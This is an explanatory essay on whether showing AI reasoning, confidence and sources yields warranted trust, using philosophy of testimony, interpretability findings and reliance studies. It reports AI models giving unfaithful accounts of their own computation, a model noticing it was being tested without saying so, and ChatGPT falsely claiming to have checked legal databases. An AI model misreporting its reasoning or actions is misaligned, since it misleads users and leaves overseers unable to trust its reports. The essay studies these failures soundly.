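# Can Transparency About AI Reasoning and Confidence Produce Warranted Trust?

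## What trust in an AI answer involves, and what the system can show

Transparency about AI reasoning and confidence means presenting, along with an AI system's answer, information that bears on whether the answer is right. This can be an account of the reasoning, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, links to sources or, mostly in mathematics and programming, a proof that a computer can check. Developers hope this information will help people decide when to trust an answer, but critics worry that it mostly makes people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

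The hope that transparency can build trust in AI predates chatbots. Explainable AI, the research field behind many of these features, developed around systems that each did one narrow task. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) describe those systems as reliable but opaque, and the challenge as getting users to trust something that did not share their language. Chatbots pose nearly the opposite problem, because they write fluently and will supply an explanation for almost anything, but neither the answer nor the explanation is guaranteed to be reliable.

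### A question about two medicines

Suppose a patient takes one medicine every day and wants to add a second for a few days. The pharmacy has closed, so she asks an AI system whether she can take the two together. The system answers yes, at the usual doses. It also provides a page of reasoning about how the body breaks down each medicine, the words "95% sure" and links to two sources. She has no medical training but has to decide whether to take the second medicine.

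A patient who takes a medicine because of an AI system's answer trusts the system. Trust, in a sense broad enough to include machines, means depending on someone or something for a task, while open to harm if it fails, in the belief that it will not. Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X, so the patient may trust the system about medicines but not about tax law. Being open to harm is also essential to trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the philosophical literature, someone who had a guarantee of the outcome would not need to trust.

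To rely on something is only to act on the expectation that it will perform, with no moral expectation attached. People rely on an alarm clock and are disappointed when it fails, but they feel betrayed when a friend gives away their secret. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by which of these reactions is appropriate. Most philosophers now describe trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what it is. Baier thought it was the other party's goodwill, Russell Hardin thought it was that party's own interest in keeping the relationship going, and Katherine Hawley thought it was a commitment that party has taken on.

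It is not obvious that a chatbot has any of these. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, find that philosophers disagree. Some hold that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. Others attribute the commitment to the people who design the system, or define trust without a moral element, for instance as relying on a system without monitoring it. The dispute matters for whom the patient may blame if the answer harms her, but much less for whether she should take the tablet tonight. That decision depends on whether the system is good at questions like hers, because a wrong answer would harm her just as much whether her attitude counted as trust or reliance.

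Trustworthiness is the trusted party's actual ability to do what others trust it to do and, where it applies, its commitment to doing so. Felt trust is the user's confidence in a system or an answer, whatever produced it. How good a system is at answering a question doesn't depend on how the user feels about it. Durán and Pozzi illustrate how much trustworthiness and felt trust can differ with Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification and whose patients very likely thought her competent. People also commonly make the opposite mistake of distrusting someone competent. For example, a listener may discount what a competent speaker says because of her gender or race, a pattern that the philosopher Miranda Fricker analysed as a form of epistemic injustice.

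Both mistakes can happen with the medicines. Suppose the system answers that the combination is safe when it is dangerous. The page of reasoning is tidy and uses the right vocabulary, the confidence figure is high, and the links name institutions the patient recognises, so she feels sure and takes the tablet. If the combination is safe and the system gets it right, she may still reject the answer because it is one curt line and she has read that chatbots invent facts. She then doesn't take the tablet and spends the night in avoidable pain.

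Even a trustworthy system will give some wrong answers. A patient has fair reason to trust a system that correctly answers 95 of every 100 questions about combining medicines, but five in every 100 patients will still get bad advice. She can use the system's track record to judge its general ability, but not to find out whether she is one of the five. Only a signal that tends to differ when the answer is wrong could help her with that.

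### Why the answer's origin is hard to read

The system that answered her is a language model, a program that takes in text, computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation uses billions of numbers, which developers set by training rather than choosing each one themselves. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers little by little until the program predicts its training text well. Further training then favours the kinds of answers that human or automatic graders score highly.

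The programmers of an old-fashioned drug-interaction checker typed in a table of medicine pairs, with a warning beside each dangerous pair, so when the program returns an answer, they can point to the row that produced it. The developers of a language model have no such row to point to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws the same contrast between generative AI and ordinary software, which does what it does because a person specifically programmed it to. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

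Developers can see a model's internal state at each step, but only as activations, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Whatever led the model to answer the patient "yes" rather than "no" is somewhere in those lists, but it isn't labeled.

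With effort, researchers can recover part of how a model reached an answer. The Anthropic team traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the sum, another computed the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. They tentatively suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. So asking a model how it reached an answer does not replace examining its computation. That examination took a few hours of human work for a prompt of only tens of words, and it captured a fraction of the computation.

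The tools have since improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two models together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation matches the original, which pushes the first model to put real information into its descriptions. Anthropic's staff used these descriptions when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not written so. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and the researchers checked their case studies by independent methods.

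Researchers disagree about whether a full account of how a model works is achievable, and two leading laboratories have stopped pursuing one directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic and a worry that, as models improve, more of their thinking happens internally and never appears in the written reasoning.

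Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in very large models. Preliminary audits of one open model, Qwen3-32B, left only about 2–4% of cases unexplained, whereas in 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. If the new estimate holds up, it is very good news for the field, but it concerns what single neurons respond to. Explaining why a model told one patient "yes" would still mean tracing a great many neurons through that answer, and the patient has neither the tools nor the access to try.

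### What the system can show instead

The patient has to judge by what appears on her screen. The table lists what could appear there and the conclusion she might draw from each item.

| What the system shows | In the medicines example | What a user would naturally conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace: the text that the model generates before its final answer | Several pages of working, false starts included | This is how the system arrived at "yes" |
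| Summary of a trace | A tidy page with the main steps | These were the steps that mattered |
| Post-hoc explanation: text written after the answer to account for it or defend it | A few paragraphs on why the two medicines do not interfere with each other | These are the reasons why "yes" is right |
| Stated confidence: the probability, or the words of certainty or doubt, attached to the answer | "95% sure" | About 95 in 100 answers with this figure are right |
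| Sources | Links to a patient leaflet and a reference page | Someone other than the system has established this |
| Formal proof: an argument in a language so exact that a program can check every step | None for the whole question; perhaps one for a dose calculation | Given the stated assumptions, the result cannot be wrong |

Leading products usually show summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning traces. Palod and colleagues report this of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the companies' instructions for developers confirm it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, is the most explicit. It states that the visible text is never the raw reasoning and that a different model from the one that answered writes the summary. On the newer models, the summary is also hidden unless the developer requests it. Anthropic says that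 preventing misuse is a reason for withholding the raw reasoning.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, likewise describes a system in which a summary of the reasoning is available on request but the raw text is withheld. The hidden reasoning can make up most of the model's output. In one sample record from the guide, it accounts for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, and calls the summaries "thought summaries". All three documents are written for developers who build on the models and who decide whether their own users see the summary or none of the reasoning.

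Some models with publicly downloadable weights are exceptions. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss both give access to their full reasoning traces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets a convention for passing along the raw text, which the company's hosted models do not provide.

The page the patient reads is therefore probably one model's summary of what another model wrote while working out its answer. Google tells developers that such summaries let them see how Gemini reached its conclusion. That is true only if the summary matches the trace and the trace matches the computation behind the answer. Researchers have serious doubts about the second match.

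A patient may be reading a post-hoc explanation rather than a summary. The two can look the same on the screen, and the explanation need not come from the model that gave the answer. In their user experiment, Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write explanations for answers that DeepSeek R1 had produced. Such an explanation might contain excellent pharmacology, but it would still be an argument for the answer, written after the answer was known. The patient would be mistaken to treat it as a record of how the system decided.

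Each item is evidence about something different. A trace or a summary is evidence about what the system did, while sources are evidence about the medicines. "95% sure" is a claim about a whole class of answers, including hers, and a proof shows what follows from certain assumptions. An item can be good evidence about its own subject without making the patient any safer. A system might give a completely accurate report of reasoning that relied on an outdated leaflet. Both links might lead to excellent reference works that do not cover this pair of medicines. A proof that the daily dose stays under a limit is of little use if someone entered the wrong limit.

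The question is which of these items, designed in what way, give a user a good reason to trust an answer and not only a feeling of trust. A good reason would support warranted trust, which is trust that is caused by the system's trustworthiness and would change if that trustworthiness changed. For the patient, this comes down to whether the page of reasoning, the "95% sure" and the two links would have looked different if the two medicines had been dangerous together and the system had wrongly answered yes.

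## What makes trust warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in an AI system as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A patient who trusts any tidy medical reasoning will sometimes be trusting an excellent system. Her trust does her no harm in those cases, but it is unwarranted because she would have trusted a bad system just as much.

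They start from what a person trusts an AI model to do, which they call a contract, even if nobody has written it down. For the patient, the contract is roughly "correctly answer questions about combining medicines". A model that keeps this contract may still break another, such as keeping her questions private. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person's trust is warranted if that ability causes it, so that making the model better or worse at keeping the contract would change the trust. If the trust would stay the same, it is unwarranted, however good the model is. Distrust is warranted when the model's inability to keep the contract causes it.

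Their example is a model with an attractive interface. A rich company can afford both a good model and a good designer, so attractive interfaces may well be correlated with accurate models across the market. But making the model less accurate would not make the interface less attractive, so a user who trusted the model because of its interface would go on trusting it. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model never fails.

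Jacovi and colleagues also propose an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust in a model, change the model's real quality (by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right) and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found that many experimenters use a similar method. In one experiment they describe, de Visser and colleagues lowered a system's reliability from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then 0%, and tracked participants' trust with a rating scale.

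Such an experiment can miss warranted trust if it is too short. Suppose the patient trusts the system because an independent body publishes the system's error rate every year. If the developer releases a worse version, her trust will not fall until the next figures come out. Her trust is warranted by the definition, because it depends on the system's quality, but she may be at risk for most of a year before her trust falls.

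### Causes, matches and reasons

People might also mean at least two other things by well-founded trust. One is the right amount of trust. Mehrotra and colleagues define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness, so someone using a system that is right 80% of the time should be 80% confident in it. Many papers call this calibrated trust, though Mehrotra and colleagues reserve that term for trust that reaches the right level through correction over repeated use. The other is trust that the person can justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and some philosophers add that the reasons must be available to the person who trusts.

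A person who meets one of these standards usually meets the others too, so only slightly unusual cases separate them. Suppose a nurse uses a system that is right 95% of the time. She is 95% confident in it because a handsome sales brochure gave that figure. Her trust is appropriate because her confidence matches the system's performance. But it is not warranted, because the same brochure would have made her just as confident in a system that was right 60% of the time. Mehrotra and colleagues accept that "not all appropriate trust needs to be warranted", and give the example of a shopper who trusts a website because its design is polished.

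Asking whether the nurse has a reason for her trust does not settle whether it is warranted. Her reason is that the manufacturer says 95%, and the answer depends on how good a reason that is. The causal definition is more useful here because it identifies what she needs to find out, which is whether a worse system would have come with a lower figure. If the manufacturer prints whatever figure an outside laboratory measures, then a worse system would have, and her trust is warranted.

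A match can also be pure luck. Suppose a man who has never used the system guesses that it is right 80% of the time, and it is. His trust is appropriate, but it is neither warranted nor justified, and he wouldn't know if the system got worse. Ferrario, in *Through the Sands of Time*, accounts for luck by judging the method instead of the single result. On this account, confidence in an AI system's trustworthiness is justified if and only if it comes from a way of assessing systems that tends to produce matches, which guessing does not.

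The requirement that people have reasons for their trust is hardest to defend when someone responds to quality but can't explain how. Consider a pharmacist who has used the system every day for a year. She hesitates over some of its answers, and those turn out to be wrong far more often than the rest, but she can't tell a colleague what bothered her. If justified trust requires reasons she can state, hers is unjustified, which seems wrong because she is better at telling when to trust the system than almost anyone who could explain it in detail. Philosophers have had the same argument about trust between people. Russell Hardin held that a rational truster estimates how likely the other person is to be trustworthy and updates the estimate on new evidence. Critics answer that the grounds for trust, such as body language, are often too many and too subtle to review consciously, and that what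 matters is whether a reliable process produced the trust.

The critics seem right about warrant, but having no reasons is still a disadvantage. The pharmacist can't teach her skill to a new colleague. If an update to the system removes whatever cue she was responding to, she may not notice that her hesitations are no longer reliable.

People can also have good reasons to trust a bad system. If a manufacturer forges its test results skilfully enough, a careful patient who reads them will trust the system. Her trust is justified in the ordinary sense, but it is much too high and the system's quality did not cause it.

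The causal definition is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify how much a person should trust a system. Suppose a user's confidence rises from 20% to 25% when a system improves from 60% accuracy to 99%. Her trust responds to quality, so it is warranted under the definition, yet she will reject many correct answers. Taken literally, the definition would even cover someone who trusted a system more as it got worse, which can't be what anyone wants. It therefore seems best to use "warranted" for why a person trusts a system and "appropriate" for how much, and to aim for both. If only one is possible, warranted trust that is somewhat too low is probably safer than trust that is at the right level by luck, because warranted trust will fall when the system gets worse.

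### A test for any transparency feature

The nurse and the pharmacist also differ in that the nurse has a view about the system as a whole, while the pharmacist can distinguish between its individual answers. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a 2023 survey, likewise separates trust in a particular decision from trust in a type of AI system or in AI generally.

Jacovi and colleagues show why the difference matters with two models that are each right half the time on yes-or-no questions. One answers at random, while the other makes its mistakes in a pattern that an explanation reveals. For example, it might score credit applications well for some groups of people and badly for others. A user who knows this can trust the second model on applications from the groups it scores well. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct, in the useful sense, means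 having access to whatever distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

For a single answer, then, the thing to ask is whether the user's trust would have been different if that answer had been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this. Call whatever the user sees the signal: a convincing explanation, say, or a passed check. Then

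P(right | signal) = P(signal | right) × P(right) / P(signal)

where P(right | signal) is the probability that the answer is right given that the signal is there. The same formula holds with "wrong" in place of "right". Dividing one by the other cancels P(signal) and leaves

P(right | signal) / P(wrong | signal) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(signal | right) / P(signal | wrong)]

The left side is the odds that the answer is right after the user has seen the signal. The first bracket is the odds before she saw it, which depend on how good the system is. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears with right answers divided by how often it appears with wrong ones. A transparency feature can contribute only through this ratio.

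Suppose the patient's system is right 80% of the time on questions like hers, and consider 1,000 of its answers.

| Signal | Among 800 right answers | Among 200 wrong answers | Share right, given the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing explanation, which comes with 90% of all answers, right or wrong | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| The answer passes a check that 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones pass | 760 | 10 | 98.7% |
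| The answer fails that check | 40 | 190 | 17.4% |

The explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds at 4 to 1. This holds however convincing readers find it, because the formula does not include how convincing a signal is. A passed check has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, and turns odds of 4 to 1 into 76 to 1. A failed check makes the answer more likely wrong than right.

How much this helps the patient depends on how much worse she considers a bad reaction than a night of pain. If she considers it 50 times worse, she should take the tablet only when the odds that "yes" is right are better than 50 to 1. The odds are still 4 to 1 after the explanation, so she should not take it then, but a passed check raises them enough that she can.

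The ratio depends heavily on how many wrong answers pass the check. If every right answer passes but half the wrong ones do too, the ratio is only 2, and passing raises the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 89%. A stricter check that passes only half the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones has a ratio of 50 and raises the probability to 99.5%. The quality of the system also matters. If a system is right only 20% of the time, an answer that passes a check with a ratio of 19 is about 83% likely to be right, hardly better than an unchecked answer from the patient's system.

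Multiplying the ratios for several signals is valid only if the signals don't tend to err together. For example, two links to pages that copied the same leaflet provide little more evidence than one link.

A ratio above 1 isn't quite enough for warrant in the causal sense. Easy questions may tend to get both right answers and tidy explanations. Tidiness would then have a ratio above 1 across all questions, and a user could reasonably give it some weight. But on any one question, the wrong answer might come with an explanation just as tidy as the right one. The attractive interface has the same problem, except that the common cause there is the company's budget rather than the ease of the question. To find out whether a feature depends on the answer being right, researchers should compare right and wrong answers to the same questions.

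The ratio also depends on who is reading. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation computed only from a model's input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, because such a reasoner has already drawn every conclusion the input supports. An explanation of this kind can therefore help only by drawing out something the reader would have missed. Everyone misses things, but some people miss more than others. If the explanation lists the active ingredients of both medicines, the patient may notice that they share one, whereas a pharmacist already knew that from the names. The proof does not cover signals that add outside information, such as a link to a leaflet.

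### What trust scores and acceptance rates can show

Many studies measure trust by asking people to rate it. Suppose patients give a system an average trust score of 5.8 out of 7, and 6.2 once the developer adds explanations. The explanations may have helped patients see how good the system is, or they might have raised the score of a terrible system by just as much. The averages can't distinguish these possibilities because they don't compare good systems with bad ones or right answers with wrong ones. They also can't show whether the trust is appropriate, since nobody knows how accurate a system should be to merit a 5.8.

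Asking about each answer separately helps, but people may not make the distinctions that researchers want. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy, but found it hard to tell the three apart.

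It is more informative to record what people do and to count right and wrong answers separately. Suppose two groups of patients use a system that is right 80% of the time, and each group accepts 76% of its answers. Patients who see only the answer accept 76% of the right ones and 76% of the wrong ones. Patients who also see the result of a check accept 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. In the group without the check, 80% of the accepted answers are right, which is no better than accepting answers at random. In the group with the check, about 95% are right. The gap between a group's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rate for wrong answers measures overreliance, and the rejection rate for right answers measures the opposite mistake.

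Studies often don't report separately how often people accept the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Several reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but neither number shows whether the AI was right on those occasions. Even the two separate acceptance rates can mislead when users know something about the subject. A pharmacist who accepts a right answer may already have had the same answer in mind. Most of the experiments therefore ask people to decide once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can then count how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

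A user who accepts most of a system's wrong answers isn't always at fault either. If her own guesses are right half the time, the system is right 80% of the time, and she has no signal to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, she does best by accepting everything. She will then accept every wrong answer and look overreliant. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, because it mixes two kinds of failure. The paper compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divides their shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Telling people the system's accuracy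 might fix reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss requires signals that better separate right answers from wrong ones, or users who pay more attention to the signals they have.

Acceptance is a behaviour, and a person can act on an answer without trusting it much. The patient might take the tablet while thinking it only 60% likely to be safe, because she is in pain and the pharmacy is closed. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions. The review by Mehrotra and colleagues supports this. Among the studies that measured appropriate trust through behaviour, the most common method was to count agreement with right predictions and disagreement with wrong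 ones, which measures reliance. Such studies may be excellent evidence of what people will do with an AI answer, but to find out what people believe, researchers also have to ask them.

Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that all such measures assume that someone knows the right answer and that the choice is already well defined. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take in bad weather. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The tool was right about the distance, but the hiker might have done better to wait or turn back. This objection limits where the likelihood ratio and the acceptance rates apply, though it doesn't undermine them where they do. Researchers can look up whether two medicines are safe together at the usual doses, so they can work out both rates. But whether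 the patient would do better to put up with the pain until morning depends partly on what she cares about, and there may be no agreed way to judge whether the system's answer to that question is right.

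## Whether an AI answer can be believed as testimony

The patient is very unlikely to test the two medicines herself, so her beliefs about them will depend on what someone or something tells her. Most people know their date of birth in the same way. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, and they disagree about what entitles a hearer to accept it. They developed their theories for human speakers, but each also implies something about what should accompany a machine's answer before anyone believes it.

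### Why people may believe what others tell them

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on other people's word. Testimony then reduces to perception, memory and inference, because she hears the words, remembers how such reports have turned out before, and draws a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the view at least to David Hume. The global version requires her to have evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could gather enough evidence for that. To check Alice's reports she might ask Bill, but then she would need Carly to vouch for Bill, and so on until she went in a circle or ran out of people. She also doesn't have time to confirm more than a small part of medicine or history on her own.

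In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) agrees that the global project looks hopeless but thinks it unnecessary, because a hearer needs evidence only that this speaker is trustworthy about this particular statement. Her first approximation of trustworthiness is a conditional: if the speaker were to assert P on this occasion, P would be true. The conditional has to hold because of facts about the speaker, such as her character and circumstances. Otherwise, someone who already knew P could call any speaker who asserted it trustworthy. One way to get the evidence is to build a track record by independently confirming many of the speaker's statements.

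Critics reply that even this requirement is too strict. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, yet she seems justified in believing his directions. Three-year-olds also seem justified in believing their parents, though they haven't lived long enough to check whether their parents are reliable.

Anti-reductionists, among them Coady and, in the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what someone tells her unless she has a reason to doubt it. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they also have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Fricker calls this default "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Jennifer Lackey objects with an example in which aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry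 tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still be irrational. Lackey concludes that the hearer needs enough reason to make belief not irrational, and that the speaker must in fact be reliable.

On the assurance view, both camps overlook what a speaker does when she tells somebody something. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that she openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and that this gives her hearer a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. She can only give this assurance intentionally, whereas a fingerprint is evidence that someone was in a shop even if he left it by accident.

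Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows the friend as well as you do, overhears. Only you received an assurance, but Evelyn's belief seems just as well supported. This seems right about how likely the belief is to be true. Unlike Evelyn, though, you are entitled to complain to your friend if the shop turns out to be shut. If the prospect of such complaints makes your friend more careful, Evelyn benefits from the extra care too, and a reductionist can count that care as evidence.

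### A thermometer, a pharmacist and a chatbot

The three theories treat instruments, experts and chatbots quite differently.

| Theory | Thermometer | Pharmacist | Chatbot | What a transparency feature should supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Compare its readings with those of a better instrument | Look at her training and past advice | Look at its error rate on similar questions | Evidence of reliability |
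| Anti-reductionism | No default right, because a reading is not an assertion | Believe her unless something seems wrong | A default is risky if wrong answers look normal | Visible warning signs |
| Assurance view | Nobody gives their word for a reading | She gives her word and can be held to it | The system writes the words, but cannot be held to them | Someone who answers for errors |

The thermometer satisfies only the reductionist's standard, but its owner can still believe the reading without supposing that the thermometer intends or has promised anything. People could in principle believe a chatbot on the same basis, but its record is much harder to interpret. A thermometer does one thing, so if it is accurate at 37 degrees, it is very likely to be accurate at 38. A chatbot that does well on questions about history may do badly on questions about medicines.

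The default right to believe testimony is more plausible for the pharmacist, because she gives warnings by hesitating, looking something up, or sending the patient to a doctor. A chatbot could give similar warnings, such as a low confidence figure or a note that its sources disagree. These would justify accepting its answers by default only if they appeared with most wrong answers and few right ones, so attaching "consult a professional" to every answer would not be enough.

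The system can't assure a patient by writing "I am sure", since it has no licence to lose and no money to pay her with. Its maker could give that assurance by promising to compensate every patient harmed by a wrong answer. The promise would also be some evidence of quality, because it would cost the company more if the system were bad, whereas an apology in the chat window costs the company nothing.

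### The argument that machines can only be relied on

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting a machine. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the usual argument before disputing its conclusion. The argument is that something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations, towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, so they can't be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on the subject, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" on similar grounds. On this view, it would be just as confused to call an AI system untrustworthy.

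The first premise draws on accounts of trust like Baier's and Hawley's, which add goodwill or commitment to reliance. Baier's example in *Trust and Antitrust* is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down. Hawley's example is a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others may come to count on the sandwiches, but he never undertook to bring any, so they would not be justified in feeling betrayed on a day he doesn't.

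Relying on a chatbot is more like telling the time by Kant's regular walks than like trusting a friend. Its developers may have trained it to write warmly, but that warmth is also a regular pattern in its output.

Defenders of trust in machines dispute different parts of the argument against it. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the demand that anything trustworthy must have a human psychology. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they derive a machine's obligations from its function. A heart ought to pump blood although it has no will, and a diagnostic system ought to find tumours. A function can come from the designer's intentions or from a history of success, as when people keep making knives because knives have cut well, and the history takes priority if the two conflict. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection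 system that can't recognise the simplest tumours because its designers left out that ability. The system works as designed but is still untrustworthy, because finding tumours is what keeps such systems in use and is therefore its function. An adaptation of Hawley's account that based the system's commitments only on its design would wrongly classify it as trustworthy.

Their critics objected that on this account a machine could betray us, which sounds absurd. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply with Hawley's example of the sandwiches, in which the colleagues are entitled to predict that the man will bring sandwiches but not to hold that he ought to. If this "ought" is what separates trust from reliance, then machines can be trusted, because there are facts about how they ought to work. The reply only partly succeeds. Hearts ought to beat, but nobody resents a heart for stopping,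 and resentment is much of what Baier had in mind.

J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise a harder objection about YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, it might do so perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, and compare it to a trustworthy gang member. Their reply is consistent, but the patient learns nothing from hearing that a system is trustworthy until she knows what it is trustworthy at doing. A chatbot whose function was to satisfy its users could be perfectly trustworthy at that and still be dangerous to her.

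On Simion and Kelp's account, a credit-scoring system plausibly has to explain its scores to people, because they need to know how to improve them, while a diagnostic system need not explain much to patients, who would understand little of it. This overlooks that explanations can also help people spot errors. A patient who can't follow the diagnosis may still notice that the explanation mentions an operation she never had.

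Another reply is that the trust is really in the people behind the machine. On this view, someone who trusts a bridge trusts those who built and maintain it. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes an intermediate position that Philip Nickel developed for medical AI, in which the user expects the system to serve its purpose but directs any blame at its designer. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, extends trust to the whole network, provided the technology is reliable and the people are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works.

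Trusting the makers provides somebody to hold responsible, as the assurance view requires, but it is less useful for deciding whether to believe an answer. The company may sincerely wish the patient well without knowing what its system will tell her. She may also rely on the company without trusting it. Baier points out that customers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poison off the shelves, whether or not they trust him to care about their welfare.

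### Testimony without a speaker

The objections to trusting machines have a counterpart in the theory of testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that the main theories require a testifier to have intentions, to be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and to be something that one can trust. Lackey restricts testimony to persons. Fricker has called automated railway station announcements "fake testimony", but she adds that a passenger who learns that the voice is automated has no less reason to believe it.

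Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for certain AI outputs. The output must state or imply a proposition, an AI system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and people must experience it much as they would a human's testimony. The system need not have intentions, and questions of trust and responsibility apply instead to the people and institutions behind it. Freiman concedes that this leaves the problem of "many hands," in which so many people contribute to an answer that it may be impossible to say who should be held responsible for it.

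The new category is a convenient name for what happened to the patient, but it doesn't help her decide whether to believe the answer. Freiman says that a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony when the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. Taken literally, that would count a lucky guess as knowledge. The resemblance to human speech doesn't help her either, because designers can increase it without making answers more accurate, for instance by making the text appear gradually as if someone were typing.

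One of Lackey's own cases gives more reason to think that people can learn from a machine. Stella, a creationist teacher, doesn't believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she has read the textbooks and teaches her pupils that they did. The pupils seem to learn this from her despite her disbelief. If so, people may be able to learn from a chatbot even if it has no beliefs. But Stella's pupils can rely on her because she passes on what good textbooks contain, and the patient would need to know whether the chatbot does the same.

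### Why the usual ways of judging a source fail

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus considers five methods people use to judge claims they find online and argues that chatbots undermine all of them. The examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, so some of the failures are dated.

Believing something on authority means believing it because it comes from an established source. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have this kind of authority because it models how people write but not the world they write about, and so cannot care whether a sentence is true. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked the legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

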